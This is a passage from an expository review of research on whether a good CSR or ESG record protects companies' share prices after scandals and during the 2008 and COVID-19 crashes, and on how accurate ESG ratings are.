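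An advantage of the design is that all the clients received the same bad news on the same day. In a study of recalls or spills, by contrast, well-rated companies may do better only because their accidents are smaller. But the case is an odd test of forgiveness, since the clients had done nothing to forgive. Investors wanted to know whether the accounts were accurate, and a record of community work is poor evidence of that. The researchers also combined strengths and concerns into one score, which could hide a benefit from having no concerns.

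### Thousands of small incidents

Newer studies use commercial databases that scan the news for negative coverage of companies, so they include far more events, most of them minor. In *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) examined 44,859 news items about American companies and found an average loss of 0.08% over three days, or about $60 million for a company of the sample's average value, $75 billion. For serious incidents reported in influential news outlets, the loss was 0.22% over seven days.

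Losses this small are hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in share prices. The three-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 4.56 percentage points, so a researcher would need about 13,000 incidents to show that an average loss of 0.08% differs from zero. Detecting a difference of the same size between two equal groups of companies would take about 52,000. Studies with a few hundred events can detect a reputational cushion only if it is large, and only because they use news important enough for a national newspaper.

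Yun studied 118,234 incidents around the world between 2008 and 2022, calling a company "green" if its ESG score was in the top two-thirds and "brown" if it was in the bottom third. Green companies' shares outperformed brown companies' by 0.08 percentage points over the three days around an incident and by 0.27 points over eleven days. For a company worth $20 billion, that is a saving of $16 million over three days or $54 million over eleven. These amounts are tiny for a company of that size, but the three-day gap is as large as the average loss.

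About half of the incidents involved more than one company, so Yun could compare green and brown companies named in the same incident. The gap was still 0.09 points over three days and 0.22 over eleven. This largely answers the objection that green companies have milder scandals, although companies in the same scandal may not be equally to blame. Because companies with middling scores count as green, the gap may be mainly a penalty for a bad record.

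Other research on ratings gives the insurance idea mixed support. Mirova, an asset manager, summarizes a study by Serafeim and Yoon in which good news about a poorly rated company produced a return about 0.75% higher than bad news did. For highly rated companies, the difference was 0.34%. Part of the smaller difference could come from weaker reactions to good news, which Flammer also found at companies with more environmental strengths.

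Brighi, Della Bina and Venturelli (2025), in *Firm value and risk*, followed 10,212 companies in 42 countries over two decades instead of measuring reactions to single events. High ESG scores softened the effects of controversies, mainly on risk, and only when the controversies were of low or moderate severity. Most people want the reverse from insurance, because they can usually afford small losses and need cover for large ones.

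Some recent work finds no protective effect. Scimex's *The higher the hope, the harder the fall* describes larger losses among companies with strong records when their ESG ratings were cut. A thesis, *The Role of ESG Ratings on Stock Market Responses to Environmental Fines*, found larger average losses for highly rated companies after fines, but mostly did not find them after controlling for other factors.

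### Forgiveness or a mistake

A smaller fall in the share price could mean that customers and regulators will treat the company more gently, so it will earn more than a disliked company would in the same position. It could also mean that investors mistakenly expect this. Yun tried to distinguish between these explanations by looking at what happened to earnings.

Outside analysts' forecasts moved much as share prices did. In the months after an incident, analysts cut their forecasts of brown companies' next quarterly earnings by about 0.34% a month, but hardly cut them for green companies. Managers, who know more about their own companies, also lowered their earnings forecasts for the year, but by about the same amount at green and brown companies. In the year of an incident, actual earnings fell by about 13% at brown companies and 10% at green ones, a difference well within the range of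 chance.

Yun also compared the forecasts with actual earnings. The more analysts cut their forecasts for a green company after an incident, the further its earnings fell short of the new forecast, which suggests the cuts were too small. Managers' forecasts for green companies didn't show this pattern. Yun concludes that investors and analysts underreact to bad news about companies they think well of.

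A smaller fall in a company's share price after a scandal may only mean that investors have underestimated the damage. Suppose a scandal will cost a $20 billion company 1% of its value, or $200 million, but investors trust the company because of its record, so its market value first falls by only $120 million. The other $80 million comes off when earnings disappoint. The record hasn't reduced the loss. Shareholders who sold in the meantime avoided part of it, and the people who bought from them took it on. A buyer of 1% of the company would have overpaid by $800,000. Fire insurance also transfers a loss, but the insurer knows it is taking on the risk and charges for it.

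Godfrey's theory says that stakeholders impose smaller penalties, which should show up in earnings. An event study that covers a few days can't distinguish a smaller penalty from a delayed one, so the cushions that Godfrey and colleagues, Flammer, and Shiu and Yang found could also reflect delayed penalties.

Yun's evidence for a mistake is not conclusive either. There may be a difference in earnings that the study failed to detect, and over a longer period the estimates favor green companies. By the end of the year after an incident, the estimated effect was a 16% fall in earnings for brown companies and a 3% rise for green ones, and the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Earnings are also an imprecise measure of an incident's effect. An incident that takes 0.08% off the share price is unlikely to have cut the year's earnings by a tenth, so many of these companies probably had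 other problems.

In Yun's monthly figures, which cover incidents up to six months old, green companies' shares were still doing about 0.12 percentage points a month better than those of brown companies. If investors had been too lenient toward green companies at first and were gradually correcting the error, those shares should have done worse. Either the correction takes longer than six months, or investors had good reason to be lenient.

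The reputational loss after a crisis also depends on who was harmed. Yun cites Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), who studied British enforcement cases and found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fine. These losses occurred when companies had wronged customers or investors, but not when the victims were outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that legal costs accounted for the fall in share prices after environmental violations, with no significant additional loss from damage to reputation. A company whose customers don't mind its pollution has little reputational loss to insure against.

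When a company loses value after bad ESG news, the loss seems to come mostly through sales. Krüger, Derrien and colleagues (2025) found in *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value* that analysts lower their forecasts after such news mainly because they expect lower sales rather than higher costs. These lower forecasts account for most of the fall in value. If so, a good record would protect a company mainly by helping it keep its customers.

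## Studies in which a good reputation made the damage worse

Some studies find that admired companies lose more than others after the same kind of misconduct. The usual explanation, called expectancy violation, is that people react to the gap between what a company did and what they expected of it. They learn more from a fraud at a company known for honesty than from the same fraud at a company with a history of fraud. Some researchers add a hypocrisy penalty, meaning that people punish misconduct more when the company had claimed high standards.

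### How a rational observer could go either way

People can punish an admired company more even when they judge it calmly and consistently. Suppose every company is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and a company is worth $1 billion more if people are certain it is trustworthy than if they are certain it isn't. If they think the chance is 90%, its reputation is worth $900 million. After a bad event, they lower their estimate of that chance, and the company's reputation loses value in proportion.

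Suppose trustworthy companies have a 2% chance of an accident each year and untrustworthy ones have a 10% chance. Among 1,000 companies that each have a 90% chance of being trustworthy, the 900 trustworthy ones have 18 accidents and the 100 untrustworthy ones have 10. A company that has had an accident therefore still has a 64% chance of being trustworthy, and it loses $257 million of its $900 million reputation. But if the event is a fraud that no trustworthy company would commit, that chance falls to zero and the company loses the whole $900 million.

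| Chance people gave the company of being trustworthy | Loss after an accident | Loss after a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $257 million | $900 million |
| 50% | $333 million | $500 million |
| 20% | $152 million | $200 million |

The most admired company loses less than a middling one after an accident, but it loses the most after a fraud. The difference depends on how often good companies have the same kind of crisis. People can give an admired company the benefit of the doubt after an accident because accidents happen to good companies too, but they have less reason to after a fraud, which good companies rarely commit.

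Even after an accident, the admired company loses more than the one with a bad name, because people here punish a company according to how much their opinion of it has changed. Minor's model predicts the reverse because it assumes they punish a company according to how guilty they think it is. A regulator may set a fine based on perceived guilt, but an investor is more likely to respond to the change in opinion, because the share price of a company with a bad name is already low.

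In this example, a fraud brings every company down to the same level, so the admired company falls further because it started higher. A true hypocrisy penalty would leave it worse off than a company that had never claimed to be good, perhaps because people conclude that its managers are skilled at deceiving them. Studies of share prices and reputation scores can't easily separate these two effects, since they usually measure how far a company fell and not where it ended up.

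### Virtuous talk

Companies often praise their own integrity or concern for others in their annual letters to shareholders. *Virtue Rhetoric in Investor Communications* (Zachary, Connelly and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of this language S&P 500 companies used, then collected reports of their unethical behavior over 12 years. The behavior ranged from sexual misconduct by a chief executive to unfair treatment of employees.

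In *Hypocrisy penalty*, Connelly and Trudell report that shares fell 1.5% overnight at companies that had talked a lot about virtue and 0.4% at companies that had talked about it little or not at all. For a company worth $20 billion, the difference is $220 million, much larger than the cushions Yun found for well-rated companies, although Yun's data contained many more trivial incidents.

Connelly and Trudell found no hypocrisy penalty at companies that investors expected to perform well. In the journal article, Zachary and colleagues more cautiously described the penalty as weaker when a company had high expected future value. Connelly and Trudell think shareholders overlook hypocrisy when they expect to make a lot of money. Investors in a company with strong prospects may also have had less need to rely on what its managers said about themselves.

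The letters show only what a company claimed. A company may also talk about integrity because it already has a problem with it, just as Kotchen and Moon found that companies did more good works after getting into trouble. In that case, some of the extra loss could come from worse misconduct or investors' existing worries about the company rather than from the talk.

### A good name in the area of the wrongdoing

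In the stock-option backdating scandal of the mid-2000s, American companies gave executives options to buy shares at an old, lower price by pretending to have granted the options earlier. If a share cost $20 in March and $30 in June, an option granted in June but dated March was immediately worth $10. Janney and Gove (2011) studied how investors reacted when companies disclosed their involvement. A good overall CSR record softened the reaction, but a reputation for good corporate governance, the area in which these companies had failed, made it harsher. Nardella, Brammer and Surdu (2020), in *Shame on who?*, cite the study as an example of how a well-governed company can look hypocritical.

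*CEO hypocrisy* reports a similar pattern in press coverage of executive pay at large American companies between 1992 and 2007. It defines excess pay as the amount above what a chief executive's skills, effort and risks would predict. Excess pay attracted more negative articles if the company gave generously to charity, but fewer if it had a good record in less related areas, such as diversity or the environment.

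A chief executive gives up little by donating company money but would give up a lot by turning down excess pay. Pay is therefore a better test of the executive's generosity, and accepting excess pay makes the charity look selfish. Excess pay dropped significantly after the press exposed this kind of inconsistency, so the penalty for hypocrisy may have improved behavior.

A good reputation can also make customers react more harshly to a failure of quality. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied American car recalls between 1975 and 1999 and found that carmakers with strong reputations suffered a larger market penalty. The penalty was smaller for carmakers that specialized in a narrow range of products and for those with few equally reputable rivals, presumably because disappointed buyers had fewer alternatives.

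This seems to contradict Minor's finding that a good product rating protected companies after recalls, but Minor measured share prices, while Rhee and Haunschild measured market share. The low-rated companies in Minor's study also had recorded product problems, so they may have faced heavier lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. Rhee and Haunschild's study is only indirect evidence about CSR because it examined a reputation for well-made cars, not for social responsibility.

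### Good products and harm to the community

Kim, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Corporate Good Deeds Become a Burden?*, tested whether the effect depends on both the type of CSR and the type of event. They combined KLD ratings with 28,716 negative news events from the commercial database RepRisk, covering 1,040 American companies between 2007 and 2018. They counted each company's strengths in products, such as quality and innovation, separately from its strengths in community relations and diversity.

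When an event concerned only the community or the government, each product strength was associated with an extra loss of 0.42 percentage points over three days, or $85 million for a company worth $20 billion. For other events, the extra loss was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Each community or diversity strength was associated with a loss about 0.16 points smaller, or $31 million, and this varied little with the type of event. Godfrey and colleagues also found that good works that benefit society at large offered protection.

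Kim and colleagues explain the contrast with research on how people judge character and ability. A dishonest person can behave well for show, so people learn more from one dishonest act than from many honest ones. When judging ability, they learn more from a success than from a failure, because an incompetent person can't fake an excellent performance but a competent person can sometimes do badly. People might therefore forgive a company with excellent products for a defect, but not for polluting a town.

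This explains why good products wouldn't help after harm to a community, but not why they would make the loss larger. Kim and colleagues suggest that product quality makes people analyze bad news carefully, while charity creates warm feelings that lead them to dismiss it. Share prices can't show whether investors think this way.

The results for product trouble are also less clear than they look. Only about a fifth of the events concerned products alone, and the 0.05-point estimate appears to cover every event that wasn't purely about the community or government. The estimate therefore doesn't show what happens when a company known for good products sells a bad one.

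The protection from community work depends on the statistical model. In the raw data, companies with more community and diversity strengths had slightly worse returns after bad news, and the benefit appeared only after Kim and colleagues adjusted for factors such as company size, industry and year. When they tried to isolate the effect of CSR by predicting each company's CSR from that of other companies nearby, neither kind of strength had a detectable effect. Those estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original results.

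### Accusations and court rulings

Every year *Fortune* magazine asks executives, directors and financial analysts to rate large companies from 0 to 10 on nine qualities. Nardella and colleagues compared changes in the average rating between 2005 and 2012 with reports of irresponsible behavior the year before. They divided their 1,518 company-years into four groups by social performance.

Irresponsible behavior alone didn't significantly lower a company's reputation. A court ruling against the company was associated with a fall of 0.12 points on average and 0.32 points among the companies with the best social performance. Only one of the nine qualities in the reputation score concerns responsibility to the community and the environment, so if the ruling had affected only that quality, its rating would have had to fall by 2.9 points to produce the 0.32-point fall.

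This fits the example of the accident and the fraud. People can believe that a responsible company is innocent until a ruling goes against it, and its good record then makes the ruling more surprising.

The ratings of companies with the worst social performance fell by 0.65 points when the companies harmed vulnerable people, such as children or the disabled, even without a court ruling. Nardella and colleagues had predicted that these companies would lose less than others, because nobody expected much of them. They suggest instead that the harm confirmed people's low opinion of the companies, and that the public punished them when the courts had not. But if both surprising and unsurprising behavior can lead to extra punishment, expectancy violation explains only part of the results. The finding could also be partly due to chance, since the study tested many combinations of companies and events.

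The survey polls executives and analysts, who may care less about irresponsible behavior than customers or employees do. Because it is yearly, it can also miss a fall in reputation that lasts only a few months.

*Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?* (Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen, 2018) provides related evidence from share prices, using 345 acts of misconduct in five European countries between 1995 and 2005, including bribery, tax fraud and environmental violations. Investors reacted more negatively when the first press reports made clear that the misconduct had happened, that the company was responsible, and that the cause was a deeper problem in the organization. Those facts would remove the benefit of the doubt, although the study's main tests concern press coverage, not companies' CSR records.

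### When a competitor misbehaves

A company can also lose value because of someone else's scandal. Akbar, Ho and Truong (2025), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, cite an estimate that the Volkswagen emissions scandal cost German carmakers $5.2 billion in sales. Companies with good records might gain from a competitor's scandal if customers and investors move to those they trust more, or lose if people start to doubt every company's claims.

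Akbar and colleagues studied American companies that had no environmental or social incidents of their own, using 10,599 company-years between 2007 and 2019. For each company, they identified the five competitors with the most similar products. After an incident at one of these competitors, companies near the top of the CSR ratings lost 3.2 percentage points more of their value than companies near the bottom. The effect was significant for two years and then faded.

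Sales growth and profitability also fell more at companies with high ratings, and institutional investors reduced their holdings in them. The extra loss was greater in industries with standardized products, where it is harder to tell companies apart. It was also greater when the competitor in trouble had a good CSR record. This supports the idea that people lose faith in CSR claims, because a competitor's record shouldn't matter much if they are only worried about the industry's dangers.

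The size of the effect is uncertain. Many other things can change a company's value over a year, and some may affect both whether a competitor has an incident and the value of CSR. To account for this, Akbar and colleagues used the number of analysts following the competitors to predict which of them would have incidents, since analysts help to uncover misconduct. This method gives an estimated extra loss of about 10%, three times the original estimate, but the margin of error runs from a 21% loss to a 1% gain.

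The University of Arkansas reported that a good record didn't protect Arthur Andersen's other clients in the Enron crisis, but not that it made their losses worse. If Akbar and colleagues are right, though, a company that invests in its reputation is also exposed to its competitors' behavior, which it can't control.

### What decides whether a reputation helps or hurts

The evidence that a good reputation makes the damage worse is broadest for crises in which the company is clearly responsible. Nardella and colleagues found extra punishment for companies with the strongest social responsibility records only after a court ruling, and Carberry and colleagues found larger losses when the company was clearly to blame. Effron and Monin's experiments on individuals are consistent with this, since good deeds in the same area as the misconduct helped only when the behavior was ambiguous.

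Intent probably matters for the same reason, because a deliberate act leaves less room for an innocent explanation. SDA Bocconi's *CSR and market reactions to adverse events* describes a study of 1,165 corrections to published accounts by 815 American companies between 2005 and 2016. Companies with strong CSR suffered a worse reaction when the correction suggested that their CSR hadn't been genuine. This is the most direct evidence on intent, but it is only one study of one kind of event.

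Several studies show that the match between a company's claims and its wrongdoing matters, but they disagree on whether a match helps or hurts. A related reputation increased the damage in the studies of backdating, executive pay and car recalls, but reduced it in Minor's study of recalls and Yun's study of ESG incidents. Intent could explain much of this, since backdating is deliberate, while even a careful manufacturer may have to recall a product. But intent can't explain why highly reputed carmakers did worse after recalls, or why Kim and colleagues found the largest extra losses when companies with good product records caused unrelated harm.

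The evidence on severity is mixed. Brighi and colleagues found that high ESG scores helped only in controversies of low or moderate severity. *Reputation as a Benefit and a Burden?* (Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues, 2016) reports that the penalty Rhee and Haunschild found followed severe recalls. But Nardella and colleagues found that longer and angrier press coverage was associated with slightly better ratings for the most responsible companies. Carberry and colleagues note that General Motors' shares fell only 1.8% in the week after a lawsuit over ignition switches linked to 124 deaths, so even terrible harm doesn't always lead to a large market reaction.

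Talking about responsibility could plausibly make the damage worse while acting responsibly reduces it, but this explanation is mostly untested in market data. Zachary and colleagues measured talk and found a penalty, while many studies that used ratings of companies' conduct found a protective effect. However, these studies also differ in their events and methods. A better test would compare companies that behave equally well but differ in how much they talk about it.

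Repetition has the weakest support, because it rests on Shiu and Yang's imprecise estimates of how protection fades after the first event.

The effect may also depend on who is judging. Zavyalova and colleagues studied donations to American universities that broke college sports rules between 1999 and 2009. As violations increased, highly regarded universities received less from non-alumni donors than other universities did, but more from alumni. With enough violations, alumni gave less too. If companies are similar, a good reputation would protect them best among customers who feel personally attached to them, and could count against them with everyone else.

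## Share prices in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 crash

American companies with good CSR ratings lost less of their value than others in the 2008 financial crisis, and some studies find the same for the COVID-19 crash of early 2020. The 2020 result depends heavily on which other differences between companies researchers adjust for. Both results are only indirect evidence for reputational insurance, because a company caught in a market crash has usually done nothing wrong.

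### Why researchers turned to crashes

Scandals are partly a company's own doing, so companies with high social responsibility ratings may lose less only because their scandals are milder. A market crash hits all companies at about the same time, and their social responsibility doesn't cause it. Researchers can check whether ratings from a year or two before a crash, when few people expected trouble, predict which companies lost least.

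This solves the timing problem, but companies still chose how much CSR to do, and those that did a lot may have been larger, richer or better run. Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2016) concede this about their study of 2008, *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance*.

People also have less to forgive in a crash than in a scandal. Nobody blamed a clothing chain for the failure of Lehman Brothers or for a virus, so it didn't need the benefit of the doubt. Minor and Morgan's theory therefore predicts that a good record won't protect a company in a crash. Godfrey's goodwill could protect it, if people stick with a company they like in hard times. But sticking with a blameless company is easier than forgiving a guilty one, so a record that helps in a crash may not help in a scandal. Protection that works only in a crash also creates little moral hazard, since a company can't cause a crash by cutting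 its safety inspections.

### Trust and the 2008 crisis

Investors need some faith that a company's accounts are honest, and workers and suppliers rely on unwritten promises, for example that the company won't drop them after one bad month. Lins and colleagues argue that when trust in companies in general falls, investors pay more for shares in the ones they still trust, and people whom a company treated well make an extra effort for it. Surveys by the public relations firm Edelman found that trust in American business fell from 58% in early 2008 to 38% a year later.

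The study measured CSR before the crisis using KLD ratings from the end of 2006 in five areas (community, diversity, employment, environment and human rights). A company's score in each area was the share of possible strengths it had minus the share of possible concerns. A company with two of four possible strengths and one of five possible concerns would score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The total across the five areas could range from −5 to +5, but most companies were close to zero. The clothing chain Gap scored 0.40 and its competitor Limited Brands scored −0.53.

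The sample contained 1,673 companies, excluding very small ones and financial companies, many of which had government support. Between August 2008 and March 2009, the shares lost 39% on average. After adjustment for industry, size, debt, cash, profitability and other factors, companies in the top quarter of CSR scores lost 4.5 percentage points less than companies in the bottom quarter. In abnormal returns, the gap was 7.3 points. About 4.8 of those points separated the bottom quarter from the next one up, so avoiding a bad record again seems to have mattered more than having an excellent one.

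The protection may have been expensive. For the median company, moving from the bottom quarter to the top for social responsibility was associated with about $45 million more a year in selling and administrative costs. If a $2 billion company's shares fell 4.5 percentage points less, it would save $90 million in value. That equals two years of the extra spending, but crashes like 2008 happen much less often than every two years.

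But companies with higher scores also did better business during the crisis. The table shows how much better a company did if its score was one standard deviation (0.381) higher.

| Quarterly measure | Difference with a higher CSR score | Average during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit as a share of assets | +0.30 points | 2.2% |
| Gross margin | +0.60 points | 38.3% |
| Sales growth | +2.55 points | −6.9% |
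| New long-term debt as a share of assets | +0.19 points | 2.26% |

High-CSR companies earned more during the 2008 financial crisis, so investors weren't simply too optimistic about them. Customers kept buying from them at higher margins, and sales per employee were also higher. The companies didn't achieve this by giving customers more credit or laying off more workers. *The Bond Market Benefits of Corporate Social Capital* (Amiraslani, Lins and colleagues, 2018) found that high-CSR companies could also borrow more cheaply during the crisis, although CSR had no link to borrowing costs over the whole period from 2005 to 2013.

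The evidence that trust was the reason is weaker. A credit shortage began in July 2007, about a year before trust collapsed, and CSR scores had no significant link to returns in that first year. That makes it less likely that high-CSR companies were simply better at coping with scarce credit. CSR also seemed to help more in parts of the United States where people are more trusting. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra return of 1.05% a month in those areas during the crisis, compared with 0.59% elsewhere. But the opposite result could also have supported the theory, since a good record might be worth most where people trust little else.

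The shares of high-CSR companies kept their gains after the crisis. Lins and colleagues attribute this to trust staying low. The Financial Trust Index, a survey that began during the crisis, supports their explanation. Only 12% of respondents trusted large corporations in December 2009, and only 16% did three years later. But Edelman's trust figure, which they had used to show the collapse in trust, is evidence against it, because it was back at 58% by early 2014.

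They also looked at the accounting scandals that began with Enron, the closest their study comes to examining wrongdoing. From October 2001 to March 2003, companies with positive CSR scores outperformed the rest by 7.3 percentage points. But the sample had only 412 companies, and CSR had no significant effect when measured by the full score instead of a simple split at zero. Most of these companies were also suffering from fraud committed at other companies. Arthur Andersen's clients were in a similar position and got no detectable protection from their CSR records, and Akbar and colleagues found that well-rated companies lost more when a competitor misbehaved.

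### The COVID-19 crash

The 2008 crisis began within the economy and lasted long enough for companies to adapt. In 2020, American share prices peaked on February 19 and fell by almost 30% in a month because of a virus. Albuquerque, Koskinen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Resiliency of Environmental and Social Stocks* that these differences make the pandemic a cleaner test than the 2008 crisis of whether corporate social responsibility protects share prices.

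A study of the COVID-19 crash used 2018 environmental and social scores from the data company Refinitiv. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 1.8 percentage points higher in the first quarter of 2020, after adjusting for size, cash, debt, industry and other factors. In a second analysis, shares of companies in the top quarter of scores outperformed the rest by 0.45% a day between February 24 and March 17, or 7.2% in total.

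The 7.2% figure is less reliable because it adjusts for steady differences in returns between companies, but not for traits that affect returns only in a crash. If large companies held up better when the market fell and also have better ratings, some of the 7.2% is due to size.

Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that the result comes from loyalty rather than a collapse of trust: responsible companies have more loyal customers, who accept higher prices, and more loyal investors, who are slower to sell. The advantage of highly rated companies was 0.53% a day if they advertised heavily and 0.30% if they didn't, which fits the explanation about customers. Their profit margins rose compared with other companies', but their sales fell relative to their assets, so their return on assets was no better. Customer loyalty could explain the margins but not the weaker sales. Companies whose investors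 favored responsible companies had steadier share prices, but not significantly higher returns.

### How an added control can remove the effect

Demers, Hendrikse and colleagues (2021), in *ESG did not immunize stocks during the COVID-19 crisis*, got the same result as Albuquerque and colleagues when they used the same controls, but the result disappeared when they added more controls.

Suppose half of a group of 200 companies are large, and the large ones are more likely to have a high CSR rating. In a crash, every large company's shares fall 20% and every small company's fall 30%, whatever its rating. The highly rated companies then lose less on average, even though their ratings made no difference.

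| | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 80 companies, each losing 20% | 20 companies, each losing 20% |
| Small companies | 20 companies, each losing 30% | 80 companies, each losing 30% |
| Average loss | 22% | 28% |

If a researcher compares only the averages, a high rating appears to save a company 6 points. This gap disappears when the researcher compares companies of similar size. The false gap equals the effect of size (10 points) times the difference between the proportions of large companies in the two groups (80% − 20%), or 10 × 0.6 = 6. A regression makes this like-with-like comparison for many traits at once.

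Demers and colleagues tested whether ratings predicted the returns of 1,652 American companies in the first quarter of 2020, adding controls in steps. Ratings predicted returns when the only control was industry, and still did after the researchers added measures of market risk, such as how closely a share usually follows the shares of small companies. Once they added company size, the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The full model explained 42% of the variation in returns, and ratings accounted for less than a hundredth of that. Higher ratings brought no benefit over the whole of 2020 either.

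The article's full title credits "investments in intangible assets" with protecting companies instead. The article measures these investments as spending on research plus a third of selling and administrative costs, built up over five years. They predicted higher returns, but the effect of ratings was statistically insignificant even when the researchers left these investments out of the analysis.

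Albuquerque and colleagues also adjusted for size and still found an effect, so size can't be the whole explanation. The combination of size and market risk may explain the difference. The samples also differed, because Demers and colleagues excluded financial and real estate companies and any company with an outsized influence on the estimates.

Controls can also hide a real effect. If CSR raises profits by winning loyal customers, comparing only companies with equal profits removes part of its effect. When Lins and colleagues adjusted for profits and sales during the 2008 crisis, the estimated effect of CSR on raw returns fell by about half, as we would expect if CSR works partly by keeping customers. The same objection applies to some of the accounting measures in the 2020 study. It is much weaker for company size, because CSR rarely turns a small company into a large one.

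In *Does CSR matter in times of crisis?*, Bae, El Ghoul and colleagues (2021) used two sources of CSR ratings for 1,750 American companies and also found no evidence that CSR protected share prices. According to IR Magazine's *Does CSR matter in a crisis?*, members of the Business Roundtable, whose chief executives had shown an interest in serving more than their shareholders, did no better than other companies.

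One possible reason, according to York University, is that companies' actions on responsibility don't match their beliefs. If so, the ratings may partly measure cosmetic work. Demers and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at the very highest scores, which they thought insincere companies were unlikely to reach, and still found no benefit. A crash may also be a poor test of sincerity, because a pandemic, unlike an accident, doesn't lead anyone to investigate a company's charity work. *The Effects of COVID-19-Period Sustainability Practices* (2025), which studies greenwashing and profits, summarizes its findings as "Gains for the Good, No Punishment for the Unethical".

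The choice of rating may account for some of the disagreement. An earlier version of the Bae study, *CSR in Times of Crisis*, found mixed results for the COVID-19 crash, depending on who supplied the ratings. But the choice of rating doesn't explain why the other two studies disagree, because each got the same result with ratings from Refinitiv as with ratings from MSCI, which took over KLD's data.

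Fund flows may also explain the resilience. Sustainable funds had record inflows in the first quarter of 2020, which could have supported the prices of highly rated shares regardless of what customers and employees did. However, much of that year's money arrived later, and Demers and colleagues found no benefit for the full year. Even if the flows helped in March, they would reflect investors' preference for a type of share rather than loyalty to a particular company.

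The 2008 result has held up better. Demers and colleagues reproduced it, but they also cite work by Berkman and colleagues (2020) suggesting that it may depend on how researchers measure returns and may not extend beyond the United States.

### Other countries and later shocks

Results from other countries are just as divided. *Were ESG firms really more resilient during the COVID-19 crisis?* (Gianfrate, 2025) summarizes a study of shares, bonds and credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) in 63 countries. All three held up better for companies with high ESG ratings only in North America. Gianfrate suggests that a company's record matters more where public health care offers less protection. In the 2008 study, by contrast, a good record seemed to add to the trust people already had.

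*Did Corporate Social Responsibility Vaccinate Corporations Against COVID-19?* (Poursoleyman, Mansourfar and colleagues, 2023) found that CSR protected companies, using a sample of 5,410 from 24 countries. *Are CSR-compliant firms more resilient during health crises?* (Pandey, Manita and colleagues, 2025) found the same for 869 Indian companies. In China, however, *Does CSR performance improve corporate immunity to the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that monthly returns were 0.8% lower at companies with high levels of CSR.

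For more recent shocks, much of the evidence comes from firms that sell ratings. Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings A Protective Instrument Amid Economic Shocks* (2025) covers the pandemic, the first months of the war in Ukraine in 2022 and the American tariffs of April 2025. Morningstar's *In Periods Including Market Stress, ESG Provides Protection, Sustainalytics Study Shows* reports that good ratings had a modest positive effect, but that its size and even its direction varied between shocks. *Crisis-Tested* (Wang and Nagy, 2025), which MSCI published soon after the tariffs, says more sustainable companies were consistently more resilient in all three. Both firms profit from the idea that ratings predict resilience, so Sustainalytics' admission that the effect varies is more informative than MSCI's claim that it is consistent.

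## How far responsibility ratings and study designs can be trusted

The market studies could understate or overstate how much social responsibility protects companies after a crisis. Responsibility ratings measure company behavior inaccurately, which tends to hide a real effect. But highly rated companies may be better run and have milder crises, and journals prefer striking results. Either problem can make an effect appear where there is none.

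### What KLD ratings measure

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, compared KLD's environmental ratings of 588 American companies between 1991 and 2003 with official records of their pollution, penalties and spills. Each extra concern in a company's rating was associated with nearly three times as much toxic waste, after adjustment for size and industry. It was also associated with 69% higher penalties two years later, and with a 16.6% chance of a major spill at that point instead of 14.0%. The number of strengths predicted none of these outcomes. Even a strength for pollution prevention had no detectable link with less pollution.

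Much of the link between KLD's environmental concerns and toxic waste exists because companies that polluted heavily in the past tend to keep doing so. Once past pollution was accounted for, each additional concern was associated with only 33% more toxic waste. A model that used a company's past emissions, size and industry explained 83.1% of the variation in later emissions. Adding all 14 of KLD's environmental ratings raised this to 83.2%.

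KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. It assigned a concern for substantial emissions to only 53% of the 32 companies that produced the most toxic waste relative to their sales, but to 81% of the 31 companies with the largest total emissions, so a concern partly reflects a company's size.

Errors in responsibility ratings may explain why Minor and Morgan, Flammer, and Lins and colleagues all found clearer benefits from avoiding a bad record than from doing good. Investors may care more about harm, but KLD also seems to measure harm better than good works, so the same pattern could appear even if investors cared equally about both. However, Chatterji and colleagues tested the ratings only against environmental harm at American sites, and a strength recorded for a greener product could be accurate without predicting a spill.

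### How much raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six providers' responsibility ratings of 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two providers' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For credit ratings it is 0.99. A company in one provider's top 10% could score below average with another.

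Differences in how raters measured the same issue caused 56% of the disagreement between their ratings. For example, one rater may judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. Differences in scope, such as when only one rater considers lobbying, caused another 38%. Differences in how much weight raters gave each issue caused the remaining 6%, so agreeing on which issues matter most would barely reduce the disagreement.

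Raters who like a company also tend to give it high scores in every category. This halo effect accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores, after adjustment for the company and the category. It is a problem for Godfrey and colleagues, Yun, and Kim and colleagues, who all compared different kinds of good record, because a company's high community score may partly reflect what the rater thinks of its products.

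Random errors in ratings lead studies to underestimate any protection that responsibility gives a company in a crisis. Suppose two raters make independent errors of the same size, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.54. Then 54% of the variation in each rating reflects real differences between companies, and the rest is noise. If each point of real responsibility saved a company 0.10% of its value in a scandal, a study using one of these ratings would find a saving of about 0.054%.

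Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, corrected for noise in ESG ratings by using other agencies' ratings to predict each rating. After the correction, the estimated link between ratings and stock returns was typically 2.1 times as large. They studied ordinary returns, not scandals, but event studies of scandals could be underestimating a real effect by a similar proportion. The correction can't remove errors that raters share, such as a bias toward large companies that publish a lot about themselves.

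### Scores that change years later

In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared two copies of Refinitiv's scores for the same companies and years (2011 to 2017), one downloaded in September 2018 and the other in September 2020. Between the downloads, Refinitiv changed its method and recalculated old scores with the new one. The median score fell by 18%, and only 70% of the top tenth in one copy was also in the top tenth in the other.

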